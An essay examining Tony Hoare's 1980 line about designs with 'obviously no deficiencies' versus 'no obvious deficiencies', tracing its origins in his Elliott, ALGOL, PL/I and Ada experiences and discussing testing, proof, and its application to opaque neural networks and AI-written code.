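# Tony Hoare's "two ways of constructing a software design" and its use about opaque AI

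## What Hoare said in 1980, and which designs he meant

In a much-quoted remark from *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, the British computer scientist C. A. R. (Tony) Hoare (1980) said that a designer can make a software design "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". A deficiency here is any way in which a design or program fails to do what it should. People often judge that against a specification, a statement of what a program must do that is separate from the program itself.

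Hoare was talking about programming languages, and he did not mention neural networks or artificial intelligence (AI) in the lecture. People now quote him about AI because most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set in training, called weights, and hardly at all on instructions that a person wrote. A network can have billions of weights. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people can read every part of it and still be unable to explain or predict its behaviour from those parts. So a network may pass every test its makers think of and have no obvious deficiencies, yet nobody can say that it obviously has none. Some researchers hope to get the missing confidence from formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets a stated specification.

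Hoare was born in Colombo in 1934, studied classics and philosophy at Oxford, learnt Russian in the Royal Navy and went to Moscow to work on machine translation, according to Kellogg College's tribute (2026). In Moscow he invented Quicksort, a fast way to sort items. He later devised Hoare logic, a system of rules for proving programs correct, and held chairs in Belfast and Oxford before joining Microsoft Research. He died on 5 March 2026, aged 92. He made the remark in a lecture in Nashville on 27 October 1980, when he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the society that gives the award, printed the text in February 1981. Hoare chose to talk about his failures because he had learned more from them than from anything he could put in a scientific article. The remark draws on two of those failures.

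### The Elliott 503

In August 1960 Hoare became a programmer at Elliott Brothers, a small computer manufacturer in London. His first large job there, which went well, was to design a compiler for a language named ALGOL 60. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Hoare started from a modest subset of the language and held to four principles. The first was security, which meant that the compiler should reject every ungrammatical program, and that any program it accepted should produce either a result or an error message the programmer could understand. So every time a program looked up an entry in a table, the system checked that the entry existed. Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted a way to switch these checks off to gain speed, and all of them said no.

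That success led to a larger project, the Elliott 503 Mark II software. It was to include a new assembler (a translator for a lower-level language), a scheme for moving programs and data between a small fast store and a large slow one, a filing system on magnetic tape, a fuller ALGOL 60 compiler and a FORTRAN compiler. The fifteen programmers missed the delivery date of March 1965 and then a revised date in June. When Hoare took personal charge, he found that nobody had planned how to share out the main store, the machine's scarcest resource. Nobody had even added up the space that the company's own software would need, and that software left no room for the customers' programs.

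The team cut the plan down and finished the ALGOL compiler on its new schedule, but it was too slow to be useful. It read two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the version customers already had, because it spent its time moving material between the main store and an extension store fifteen times slower. A week's work doubled the speed to four characters a second, and two more weeks brought it to eight. Hoare then abandoned the whole project, discarding more than thirty man-years of programming.

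Each of Hoare's managers had a different theory of what had gone wrong. Andrew St. Johnston, a general manager from the parent company, shouted his at Hoare: "You let your programmers do things which you yourself do not understand." Hoare first thought St. Johnston was out of touch, since no one person could understand a modern software product of that size, but later decided he was "absolutely right". At an all-day inquest on 22 October 1965, Hoare and his senior programmers also blamed overambition and vague specifications. They wrote that unclear specification is "one of the surest signs of a deficiency in the program it describes". To recover, small teams visited groups of customers, picked the easiest request, and took on nothing that would need more than three months. Hoare allowed nothing that he did not himself understand, and within a year the company had recovered.

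Hoare told this story fifteen years later, as the man responsible, and the faults he lists (no storage budget, schedules nobody believed) would make a simple design fail too. But the story shows what he meant by complexity. The Mark II software had grown until nobody could keep all of it in mind, so even a mistake as basic as running out of memory went unnoticed until the delivery dates had passed.

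### The ALGOL committee

A week after the inquest Hoare was in St. Pierre de Chartreuse, in France, for a meeting of the international working group that looked after ALGOL. In May the group had asked the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth to turn its suggestions for a successor to ALGOL 60 into a single design, and Hoare was delighted with the result. As he tells it, the group then set Wirth's draft aside in favour of a short, incomplete and barely comprehensible document for a more ambitious language. He warned them about "obscurity, complexity, and overambition", and they took no notice. His next sentence is the remark about two ways of constructing a software design, which he gives as his conclusion from the episode.

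The committee's minutes give a less clear-cut picture. Lindsey, in *A History of ALGOL 68*, found that the group had three drafts to consider that October. One, by the Dutch computer scientist Aad van Wijngaarden, was indeed very hard to read. Despite Hoare's misgivings, the group resolved to describe its future language in van Wijngaarden's notation, but it spent most of the week discussing the language itself in terms of the proposal by Wirth and Hoare. It then asked Wirth, Hoare, van Wijngaarden and a fourth member, Gerhard Seegmüller, to write an agreed report together. The main split came in April 1966, when the four could not agree on how programs should pass information to their subroutines. The group left van Wijngaarden as sole editor only in October 1966. Lindsey joined the project late and helped to revise the language afterwards, so he is hardly neutral, but he worked from documents,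 while Hoare relied mainly on memory.

A paper from the time supports Hoare's main point, that the simpler design lost because it was not ambitious enough. *A Contribution to the Development of ALGOL*, which Wirth and Hoare published in June 1966, reports that the October meeting found Wirth's draft too small an advance on ALGOL 60, and that the draft then lost its official standing. Wirth later built it as ALGOL W.

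Their paper also gives the best idea of what Hoare counted as simple. They wrote that a language's power should come from "unifying simplicity", and that for each purpose a programmer should find "exactly one obviously appropriate facility". Van Wijngaarden had a different idea of simplicity, which he called orthogonality. He wanted to take very few concepts and let programmers combine them without restriction. The two men disagreed over references, values that tell a program where to find another piece of data. Hoare wanted references to point only to records, which are bundles of named data such as a person's name and age. Van Wijngaarden let them point to anything, including other references, and Lindsey thinks the result is one of the cleanest languages around. At a colloquium in Zürich in May 1968, critics called the draft obscure and complex, while its authors defended it as clear and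 simple. Hoare's opponents thought they were choosing simplicity too, because they believed that fewer rules made a simpler language. Hoare thought that fewer rules would leave programmers with more things that could go wrong.

The group accepted the language, by then named ALGOL 68, in Munich in December 1968. Hoare helped propose the motion that sent it on for approval, with a covering letter saying that opinions were divided, then joined a minority report against it in the last hour of the meeting. In the lecture he misquotes that report as calling the language a failure "as a tool for the reliable creation of sophisticated programs", a phrase that does not appear in the signed text, which Lindsey reprints. The signatories, among them the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, called the whole effort a failed experiment, complained about the size and inaccessibility of the defining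 document, and judged the language itself "obsolete". The charge of "overwhelming complexity" against the language is Hoare's own, from 1980. He also says the parent federation suppressed the minority report. The federation's technical committee did refuse to forward it, but the *ALGOL Bulletin* printed it.

### What quotations of the line leave out

Hoare's sentence opens with "I conclude that", which people usually drop when they quote it. This turns a lesson from one committee's decision into something like a general law. Kellogg College's tribute drops the phrase and adds a comma. Other versions run straight on into "The first method is far more difficult", which begins a new paragraph in the printed lecture. Sources date the line to either 1980, when he spoke it, or 1981, when it appeared in print.

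The paragraph after the line matters more than any of this, but most quotations omit it or stop after its first sentence. Hoare compares making a design simple to discovering the simple physical laws beneath complex phenomena, and says that both take skill, devotion and even inspiration. A designer must also accept objectives "limited by physical, logical, and technological constraints", and compromise where objectives conflict. Hoare adds that "No committee will ever do this until it is too late". On this account, making a design simple partly means having it do less, so someone who wants everything the ALGOL 68 committee wanted cannot simply choose an obviously correct design that provides it.

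He had been saying something similar for years. Hoare (1974), in *Software Design*, an essay with the subtitle *A Parable*, compared computer specialists to a pagan priesthood whose sacred books are the software manuals. He describes working through one manufacturer's manual of a little over a hundred pages, which presupposed three other volumes he did not have. The worked examples were good, and he felt that he had understood them until he tried a new problem of his own. Then he could only copy the "incantations" with as few changes as possible and see what happened. Complexity is easy to pursue, Hoare wrote, while simplicity is "one of the most difficult and challenging activities of the human mind". (A web copy of the essay carries the date 1975. Oxford's computer science department lists it under 1974, and the introduction to the web copy, written in 1999, calls it 25 years old, so 1974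 is the better date.)

### PL/I, Ada and the price of reliability

Hoare explains why complexity is so bad for reliability only when he turns from ALGOL to PL/I, a language that IBM meant to serve every kind of computer application. Between 1965 and 1970 he sat on the European committee charged with standardizing PL/I, and he chaired it for a time. The language description that arrived in March 1968 had already been through about seven thousand corrections and changes, and it needed twelve more editions before it became a standard in 1976.

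Hoare objected that the features of PL/I interacted. To know that one part of a program was correct, a programmer had to check that every other part had avoided all the traps in the language. He argued that nobody could write a wholly reliable program or compiler under those conditions. This is a stronger complaint than saying the language was large, because a large design might still be manageable if its parts could be checked one at a time. He had urged the committee to cut the language down until a professional programmer could understand it and take responsibility for the results. He lost again, and concluded that money can get almost any software built, sold and used, but cannot buy reliability. He said that "the price of reliability is the pursuit of the utmost simplicity", and that the very rich find this price the hardest to pay.

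His last example, the programming language Ada, was still in development in 1980. The United States Department of Defense was sponsoring it, and Hoare had been advising the project since 1975. The project's original aims included reliability and even simplicity, but in his view the designers had gradually given these up for more features, some of them dangerous. He singled out exception handling, a mechanism for dealing with errors while a program runs. He believed that careful removal of features could still produce a good language, but the sponsors had ruled out subsets. So he appealed to American programmers and citizens not to allow Ada "in its present state" to be used where reliability is critical, and named nuclear power stations, cruise missiles, early warning systems and missile defence. He warned that the next rocket to go astray because of a programming language error might carry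 a nuclear warhead. Hardly anyone had used Ada yet, so he had no failures of it to cite and argued instead from its likeness to the earlier languages.

He ended with the fable that gave the lecture its title. An emperor, once tricked into walking out naked, orders his servants to drape every new suit on top of the old ones. His minister hires a famous tailor, who studies the heap of clothes on the throne and advises taking some off. The courtiers decide that the tailor has lost his wits, and he collects his fee and goes home. The emperor, meanwhile, has crawled out from under the pile one hot morning and left to live as a swineherd. The tailor could never make his clients see that "their clothes have no Emperor", and he plainly stands for Hoare, a consultant whose advice was ignored.

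Ada's supporters have long complained that people repeat Hoare's warning without mentioning that the language was later revised. *The 1980 ACM Turing Award Lecture The Emperor's Old Clothes* (McKennot, 2002) started an online argument in which several Ada programmers replied that Hoare had been criticizing a draft. They said the designers had revised it before the 1983 standard and dealt with some of his objections, though exception handling stayed.

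Hoare wrote more kindly about Ada in his foreword to the textbook *Ada* by Watt, Wichmann and Findlay (1987). Two Ada supporters transcribed the foreword separately, Goodenough (1989) in *Hoare, Ada, and safety/complexity* and the other thirteen years later in McKennot's thread, and the passages they share agree almost word for word. Hoare credits Ada with "many excellent structural features" and looks forward to a "rapid and widespread improvement in programming practice". He also blames the combination of so many complex features for the long delay in producing good compilers.

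It is debatable how much of a retreat this was. Jacky (1990), in *Source of Tony Hoare's Ada speech*, thought Hoare was less alarmed in his later writings. Richard Pattis, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the foreword had a deliberate double meaning. Pattis (1989) pointed out that Hoare edited the series in which the book appeared and wrote forewords for most of its titles, and that he praises the ideas behind Ada and learning about it, but never using it. Parts of the full text support this reading. Hoare hopes the book will help those who have the "privilege or obligation" to use the language, which is odd wording for someone who had been won over. But he had objected to the 1980 version of Ada, and the language had changed by 1987. He could welcome the newer version without taking back anything he had said in Nashville, and he did not use the foreword to withdraw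 his argument about simplicity.

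## The difference between "obviously no deficiencies" and "no obvious deficiencies"

Hoare's two phrases differ in what "obvious" applies to. If a design has obviously no deficiencies, any competent person who inspects it can see that it has none. If it has no obvious deficiencies, the people who inspected it found none, but it may still have many. A design of the first kind also fits the second description, but the reverse doesn't follow. An inspector's report of finding nothing wrong is therefore much stronger evidence that a design has no deficiencies when the design is simple than when it is complicated.

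Neither phrase has a definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a deficiency. At the 1965 inquiry into the Elliott failure, Hoare and his programmers listed seventeen criteria of software quality and called such criteria "totally incompatible", so a designer has to balance them against one another. For example, a compiler that translates every program correctly, but at two characters a second, has no deficiencies if its specification covers only correctness, but is useless if the specification also covers speed.

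Whether a design obviously has no deficiencies also depends on the reader's training and how much time they have. When Hoare invented Quicksort, he found it very hard to explain, and his boss bet him sixpence that it would not beat the method they already had. Then, around Easter 1961, he took a course on ALGOL 60 and learned about recursion, which lets a procedure call itself. He saw at once how to write Quicksort down. The method had not changed, but the new notation made it clear. Hoare also complained that the experts on the ALGOL committee could not see defects that were plain to him.

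Hoare's two ways do not cover every design. The Elliott 503 Mark II software was complicated, but its deficiencies became obvious as soon as anyone measured its size and speed. Hoare was warning about complicated designs that pass inspection despite their deficiencies.

### What a clean review is worth

A made-up example shows how much depends on the reviewers' chance of missing a fault. Suppose there are 1,000 simple designs and 1,000 complicated ones, and half of each group have a serious fault. Reviewers never raise a false alarm, but they miss the fault in 5% of the faulty simple designs and 95% of the faulty complicated ones.

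The reviewers pass all 500 sound simple designs and 25 of the faulty ones, so a simple design that passes has a 25 in 525 chance of containing a fault, or about 4.8%. They also pass all 500 sound complicated designs and 475 of the faulty ones, so a complicated design that passes has a 475 in 975 chance, or about 48.7%. The review cuts the risk by a factor of ten for simple designs and hardly changes it for complicated ones.

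In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the review and m is the chance that reviewers miss it, the chance of a fault after a clean review is pm / (pm + 1 − p). Starting both groups at 50% probably understates the risk for the complicated designs, which are likely to have more faults to begin with. If 90% of them were faulty, the chance of a fault after a clean review would still be about 89.5%. "Obviously" is slightly too strong a word for the simple designs, because they keep a 4.8% risk that would disappear only if reviewers never missed anything.

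A team that finds no faults cannot tell from that alone whether it misses 5% of faults or 95%. It needs some other reason to think it would have noticed a fault, and Hoare's reason was that the design was simple enough to understand.

### What tests can add

In *The Humble Programmer*, his own Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra (1972) granted that testing a program can be very effective for showing that bugs are present, but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". There are usually too many cases to test them all. A program that adds two 32-digit binary numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years.

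Tests can support a weaker claim, about how often a program fails. Suppose it fails on a proportion p of the inputs it receives in real use. The chance that n independent tests, drawn from those inputs, all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n (the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3). So if n tests produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1%.

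Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion tests. If each test is an hour of operation, that is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, even fault-tolerant software, in which separately written versions of a program back each other up. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

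Even the modest levels depend on the tests resembling real use. If nobody entered a program's maintenance mode during the trial, thousands of clean runs are no evidence about that mode. The rule also gives no protection against an attacker, who looks for the input that fails instead of drawing inputs at random. Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs starts again whenever a programmer changes the program. None of this contradicts Dijkstra, because a program with a great many faults can still have a very low failure rate if people seldom run into them.

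Dijkstra wanted programmers to confine themselves to "intellectually manageable" programs, which is close to Hoare's simple way, and to develop each program together with a proof that it was correct. He thought this could produce systems virtually free of bugs, for a few percent of the effort then required, well before the end of the 1970s. Hoare's complaints in 1980 suggest that this didn't happen.

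### Proof, from Turing to Hoare

A proof can cover every input at once, and people had the idea early. Hoare mentions in his lecture that he had only just discovered a short talk on the subject by Alan Turing, *Checking a large routine* (Turing, 1949), which he dates to 24 June 1950. Turing actually gave the talk a year earlier, on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, according to the archive at King's College, Cambridge.

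Turing wanted a way for one person to check another's long program without having to take it in all at once. He compared this to checking a sum, in an example that *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces. Five four-digit numbers add up to 26,104. Given only the total, the checker has to do the whole sum in one go, because of the carries. If the person adding also writes down the total of each column, the checker can confirm each column separately and then do one small addition.

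In a program, assertions serve the same purpose as the column totals. Each assertion is a statement of what the machine's store should contain at a certain point. The checker confirms that each one follows from the one before it and the few instructions in between. Turing also wanted the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops, so that the checker could confirm that the program ends. His example program computed n factorial (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n) by repeated addition.

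The method was sound, but Turing left a gap in the example. He noted that the answer had to be smaller than 2<sup>40</sup>, but said he had ignored this condition. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that Turing probably had in mind the Manchester Mark 1, which stored numbers in 40 binary digits. The largest factorial that fits in that space is the factorial of 14.

Twenty years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned this kind of reasoning into a small system of rules, building on work by the American computer scientist Robert Floyd. Its basic statement, now known as a Hoare triple, is usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C starts, then Q will be true when C finishes. (Hoare originally put the braces around the program instead.) His worked example divides x by y, both whole numbers and neither of them negative, by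 subtracting y again and again:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, where q counts the subtractions and r is what remains. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with r = 17 and q = 0, passes through r = 12 and r = 7, and stops at r = 2 and q = 3. That run tests one case, while the proof works for all numbers. The proof depends on finding an invariant, something that stays true throughout, which in this case is x = r + y × q.

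The invariant, x = r + y × q, is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each turn of the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which adds y to y × q, so the total stays the same. The loop can end only when r is less than y. So when the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r < y, which means q is the quotient and r the remainder. In the triple, P is "true", since the program needs no further condition on x and y, and Q is the pair of facts just proved. Hoare's full version takes twelve lines, each citing a rule or earlier lines.

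If y is 0, however, the program subtracts 0 forever. The triple is still correct, because it covers only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare pointed out that his rules could not show that a program stops, which Turing had addressed with his decreasing quantity. Every line of the twelve-line proof is valid, but a reader who took it as proof that the program "works" would be mistaken about the specification.

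Proof complicates Hoare's choice between two ways, because a program can now be proved free of deficiencies, by a given specification, without this being obvious to anyone who reads it. Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) explains that this is possible because, in principle, each line of reasoning depends on at most two earlier lines, while each line of code depends on the behaviour of every other line in the system. The checker therefore needs to find only each step of the proof obvious, not the whole program. Simplicity still helps a good deal. In 1969 Hoare expected to extend his rules to most features of programming without great difficulty, "provided that the programming language is kept simple", but he expected programs that used jumps and pointers to need elaborate proofs.

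### The binary search bug

Binary search looks like an ideal case of the simple way, but a bug went unnoticed in two versions of it. To find an entry in a sorted list, the program looks at the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeats. This takes about a dozen lines. Jon Bentley, who taught the method at Carnegie Mellon, proved his version correct and tested it before publishing it in *Programming Pearls* (1986). His former student Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

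The fault is in the line that finds the middle, which adds the lowest and highest positions and divides by two. A standard 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the lowest position is 1,500,000,000 and the highest is 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000, but it wraps round to −794,967,296. Half of that is still negative, and no list has a negative position. Java checks every lookup, as Hoare's first compiler did, so the program stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable. One fix is to add half the distance between the two positions to the lower one, which gives 1,750,000,000 here.

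Bloch concluded that a program has to be tested as well as proved correct. But the bug can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which he says were inconceivable in the 1980s, so no test that Bentley could have run would have caught it. The proof failed because it treated the middle position as the true average of the other two, which isn't always so on a computer, where integers have a limited size. Hoare had warned about this in 1969, when he set out three ways a machine might handle a number that is too large and explained that a proof which depends on one of them should state it as a condition.

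This is still awkward for the 1980 claim. Expert readers looked at a dozen lines, thought that there were obviously no deficiencies, and were wrong for twenty years. Bloch also got one of his own repairs wrong, and corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work. So people can be mistaken about what is obvious, and a small design only reduces the risk. A small design does make a fault easier to deal with once somebody finds it, and Bloch could point to a single line and explain what was wrong with it in a paragraph. Bentley's program also had no such deficiency for anyone whose specification limited lists to fewer than a billion entries.

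### Complexity that belongs to the problem

A different objection is that some programs cannot be simple. In *No Silver Bullet*, the American computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools and methods of the day, and essential ones, which come from what the software has to do. A payroll program has to follow the tax rules, even those that make little sense, and exchange data with bank systems that other people designed. Brooks argued that redesigning the software alone cannot remove this kind of complexity.

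Hoare compared the search for a simple design to the discovery of simple laws behind complex phenomena. Brooks rejected the same comparison, though without mentioning Hoare. He wrote that physicists can believe there are unifying principles to find, but "no such faith comforts the software engineer", because much of the complexity in software is arbitrary and comes from human institutions. If Brooks is right, a payroll system may have no simple design to find, even for a designer with all the skill and devotion that Hoare asked for.

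The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Hoare also said in Nashville that programmers "are always surrounded by complexity" because their applications are ambitious and their objectives conflict, and he objected to a programming language that added more. In Brooks's terms, he was attacking accidental complexity, and Brooks agreed that an over-elaborate language becomes a burden. They differed about Ada. Brooks called it "perhaps over-rich" but didn't consider this fatal, because programmers could learn a subset.

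Hoare's advice applies only to complexity the designer is free to leave out. For example, only the government can simplify its tax rules, so a programmer writing tax software has to implement them as they are.

Brooks also doubted that mathematical proof would close the gap. He noted that proofs can contain mistakes, and that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, while the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. When the complexity is essential, the specification may itself run to hundreds of pages, and we again have to ask whether it obviously has no deficiencies.

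### Reliable software without proof

The strongest evidence against the 1980 lecture comes from Hoare himself. By 1996 he thought program correctness had turned out to be a "far less serious" problem than people had predicted, although programmers had proved hardly any software correct. He cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of these deaths, mostly through wrong doses in radiation treatment for cancer. The complicated way of designing software seemed to be working. Telephone exchanges, for example, ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year.

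Hoare credited ordinary engineering. Managers had learned to make designers defend their work in front of experienced colleagues before a project could move on. Testing had also improved, and Hoare answered Dijkstra by arguing that a good test checks the methods that produced the program as much as the program itself. If a team plans severe tests in advance and the program passes them all the first time, it is hard to believe that the team's methods are badly wrong. People's working habits can therefore give a reason for confidence that the 3/n rule leaves out.

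It was harder to explain why debugging works, since fixing individual bugs does nothing about their source, just as swatting mosquitoes does nothing about the swamp. Hoare guessed that there are two kinds of bug, those that cause trouble immediately and those that hardly ever do. Programmers find and remove the first kind early, and everyone then lives comfortably with the second, because people use even general-purpose programs in very stereotyped ways.

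Hoare gave a rough calculation for a mature system. Suppose users find a hundred new errors a year, each so obscure that it would not be expected to recur for five thousand years. The code must then contain about half a million such errors, and a thousand years of repairs would reduce the error rate by 20%. This is a good example of a program with no obvious deficiencies. Hoare thought that, past a certain point, supplier and customer are both better off leaving such errors alone.

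His other explanation was over-engineering, in which programmers add checks against errors that should never occur. Programs that checked for implausible data in a running system and reset it had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. This approach suited telephone exchanges, where nobody notices the occasional lost call, but Hoare said he could hardly recommend it for air traffic control. He also warned that the extra code might add to the problem it was meant to solve.

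Hoare said in 1980 that money could not buy reliability. The 1996 paper shows that it can buy quite a lot of it, through reviews, tests and spare computing power. Some of the money did go on simplicity, though, because plenty of cheap memory let programmers avoid clever tricks and ban risky features such as pointers. Hoare also traced several everyday habits back to research on proof, including programming without jumps and having the compiler check that each variable holds the right type of data.

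The distinction itself holds up best, because a reliable program can still contain faults, and the 1996 paper explains how. The explanation depends on people continuing to use the software in much the same way. Hoare noted that error rates often shoot up again when a supplier delivers a new version, and that timing faults in parallel processes can lie hidden for years before causing a failure that costs many millions. The binary search bug was harmless while lists were short, but it began to cause failures when companies like Google had lists of a billion entries to search.

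## How the line applies to neural networks, and who has applied it

### Who has quoted the line about AI

Programmers often quote Hoare's line, but there are few documented cases of anyone applying it to AI. Two date from March 2026, the month he died, and both are about code that AI systems write, not the neural networks themselves.

The longer one answers the common complaint that nobody can trust AI-written code because the system producing it may give a different result each time. Simpson (2026), in *Vibes vs Amplification*, replied that software was never as predictable as this complaint implies. Engineers don't always read the requirements, testers don't always follow the script, and a widely used Haskell compiler doesn't reliably produce identical output from the same source code. He then quoted Hoare, with "software design" shortened to "software", and said he was not sure that AI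 makes the existing uncertainty meaningfully worse.

Simpson is right that people often compare AI-written code with an ideal that few human programmers meet. AI agents found bugs in his own work. But Hoare's distinction isn't about predictability, since a program can do the same thing on every run and still have a fault that nobody has noticed, as Bloch's binary search did. The compiler is also a weak example, because two versions of a compiled program can differ in their bytes and still behave identically.

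The other case is a short comment in an online discussion of Miles's *Tony Hoare 1934 2026* (2026), a personal tribute. One programmer quoted the line, and another replied that the industry had now permanently chosen the second way through vibe coding, which Simpson defines as asking an AI agent to write code that you cannot read or understand. A little evidence supports the commenter's view, though it comes from one programmer's experience, mostly with Python. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes AI-written code as readable but commonly two or three times as long as it needed to be, which gives reviewers more to check.

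Two others in the discussion thought a different passage of the lecture suited AI, where St. Johnston shouts at Hoare for letting his programmers do things he did not understand. One of them argued that people who delegate work to programmers, compilers or large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) must understand the consequences or suffer them. This passage fits AI better than the famous line because it applies to anyone who relies on work they cannot follow, however simple or complicated the design.

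Several writers connect Hoare with AI-written code without using the line. Brightmoor (2026), in *Hoare's question*, argues that informal checking used to work because programmers remembered why they had made each choice, whereas an AI agent's reasons usually disappear when the session ends. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, cites Hoare's 1996 paper on how software became reliable without proof. Most tributes to Hoare had no reason to mention AI. The Computer History Museum's *In Memoriam* (Spicer, 2026) quotes the line at the top and presents Hoare as someone who thought software should be as reliable and elegant as a mathematical proof.

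Hoare himself seems to have published nothing about machine learning. The closest he came was in 2012, when he said in *Tony Hoare on the Turing Centenary* that he expected computers to become able to answer programmers' general questions about their programs. He thought a computer would then understand a program's details "certainly better than the programmer", while the programmer would understand its purpose much better. In the abstract of a talk, *Can computers understand their own programs?*, he proposed a standard of understanding that allows the computer to fail on some questions. He was thinking of software that reasons about programs by Turing's method, not of neural networks. Still, he had once allowed nothing at Elliott that he did not himself understand, and he was now content to leave the details to a machine.

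### Short programs and billions of weights

Hoare's phrase "constructing a software design" describes a neural network badly, because people design only part of it. They choose how to connect the nodes, the small units that do the arithmetic, and they write the program that trains the network. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching version of a language model, has about 300 lines of code for the network's structure and another 300 for the training loop, and can reproduce a model with 124 million weights. A competent reader could check those 600 lines and still not know what the trained network will do.

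A simple program can produce a neural network that is very hard to understand. The Elliott software was too big for anyone to keep in mind, but a person had written each piece and could in principle explain why. Nobody chose the individual weights in a network, so no programmer can explain them in that way. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes modern AI engineering as building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, without trying to comprehend minds.

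Conventional software can also depend heavily on material other than code. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent out a faulty configuration file in July 2024. The file caused failures on 8.5 million Windows machines and an estimated $5 billion or more in damage. CrowdStrike had validated its last code release months earlier, and this release contained only data. Nearly all of a neural network's behaviour comes from data rather than code, so checking the code covers even less.

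Opacity is also different from complication, as a tiny network shows. It takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1. One node adds them. A second node adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The network's output is the first node's value minus twice the second's:

| Inputs | First node | Second node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
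| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network detects whether exactly one of its inputs is 1, and anyone can see why it works. A large network does much the same kind of arithmetic, but people usually can't say what a particular weight is for. A payroll program may be just as hard to keep in mind all at once, but a programmer can look up any of its rules and find which tax law it implements.

Readable names can mislead people too. According to *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, labelling part of a conventional model "tree" doesn't show that this part reliably represents trees. The binary search bug supports this, since expert readers believed that a line meant to find the middle of a list did so. With a neural network, at least everyone can see that they don't understand it, which should make them less impressed when a review finds nothing wrong.

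### Boiten's argument

Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, makes the fullest case that networks cannot have the kind of assurance engineers want. Assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, together with the evidence and argument for it. His article, *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024), does not quote Hoare, but the reasoning is close to Hoare's complaint about PL/I, that nobody could check one part of a program without checking all the others. It goes roughly like this:

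1. Engineers cope with large systems by composition. They work out what each part does, then work out what the whole does from the parts and the way they fit together.
2. In a neural network, a precise formula determines what each node does, but neither the formulas nor the connections help much to explain what the whole network does.
3. The network therefore has no meaningful parts that engineers could develop, check or reuse separately.
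4. This leaves only tests of the whole system after training.
5. Such tests cover almost nothing. There are too many possible inputs, and if a system's answers vary, one correct answer shows only that it can get the question right, not that it usually will. The whole network also takes part in every computation, so testers cannot say which portion of it they have covered.

Boiten adds that retraining a network to fix one fault may create others. He concludes that using current AI systems in serious applications is irresponsible, and that safety work based only on testing is "intellectually dishonest".

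Léon Bottou had made a similar argument earlier. As *Deep Learning* (2018) recounts, he pointed out in 2015 that aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, and that machine learning had no comparable guarantees.

The fifth step is too strong. The 3/n rule doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are, so failure-free tests that resemble real use can support a modest claim about a network's failure rate even if the possible inputs are practically endless. Teams can also rerun their old tests after retraining, though they learn little about behaviour they never tested. But Boiten is right that testing cannot support claims of the very low failure rates that aircraft need.

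Boiten also believed that current generative AI was a dead end, and that exponential increases in data and effort would make its output more plausible but not fundamentally more reliable. This separate forecast has held up badly. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when that tier was launched in July 2025. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months until it ran reliably on millions of developers' machines.

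Boiten might answer that these results come from settings where mistakes are easy to catch. A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath problems, and Dix's example was a translation from one programming language to another, so there was an older version to compare against. Boiten had accepted AI in limited roles where other parts of a system can reliably detect its errors. But the forecast was about how reliable the systems would become, and they have become much more reliable. His argument about assurance still holds, because a system can improve greatly without anyone being able to explain why it works or when it will fail.

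### Putting simpler systems around the network

Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon, agrees that the foundation of generative AI is statistical, but she draws a milder conclusion. She thinks engineers should decide how much confidence each application needs. The required confidence should rise with the harm a failure could do and with the degree of automation, because people are less likely to notice a problem in time when more is automated. She points out that most ordinary software is only good enough for its purpose.

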